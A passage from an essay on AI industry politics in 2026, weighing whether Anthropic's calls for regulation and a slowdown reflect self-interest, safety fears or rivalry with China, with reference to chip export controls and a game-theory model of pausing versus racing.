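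Trump took the opposite view, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* responds with the economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century earlier, that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. But some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the federal rules. Both would expose Anthropic, which has a great deal of money to lose in court. Others complain that he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

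A company can have all these motives at once, and they would lead to different behavior only if circumstances changed. If Congress passed nothing and Google kept releasing models, a company that had acted to gain an advantage would have little reason to keep its delays and waiting periods, but one that feared its own models would keep at least those that protected it from another accident.

### China as the common rival

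Wendt thought that a shared outside threat could bring rivals together, and American companies can point to China as one. Amodei limits the second part of his plan to companies in democratic countries, and told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In his November proposal, he asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese access to data centres abroad, and act against distillation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports three bills for this purpose, including the MATCH Act.

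Amodei wants chip controls partly to give the United States room to slow its own AI development, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause while the follower prefers to race to take advantage of the pause. In the model, the follower's preference changes when it comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper notes that Amodei's September essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

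Chinese state media dismissed the call for a slowdown as a bid to preserve American dominance. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

Still, most of what the companies did in 2026 does not depend on having China as an enemy. OpenAI paused because of its own agents, and an evaluator inside Anthropic is useful whatever China does. The July letter called for an international effort. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, signed the same accord as Anthropic, which wants to stop those sales. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from controls that weaken its Chinese competitors, so its support for such controls is poor evidence that it needs a common enemy to cooperate with OpenAI.

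Fear of China matters more for the larger steps that nobody has taken, such as a legal limit on the speed of development. It has hindered cooperation on these steps at least as much as it has helped, since Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, suggest he might still refuse.
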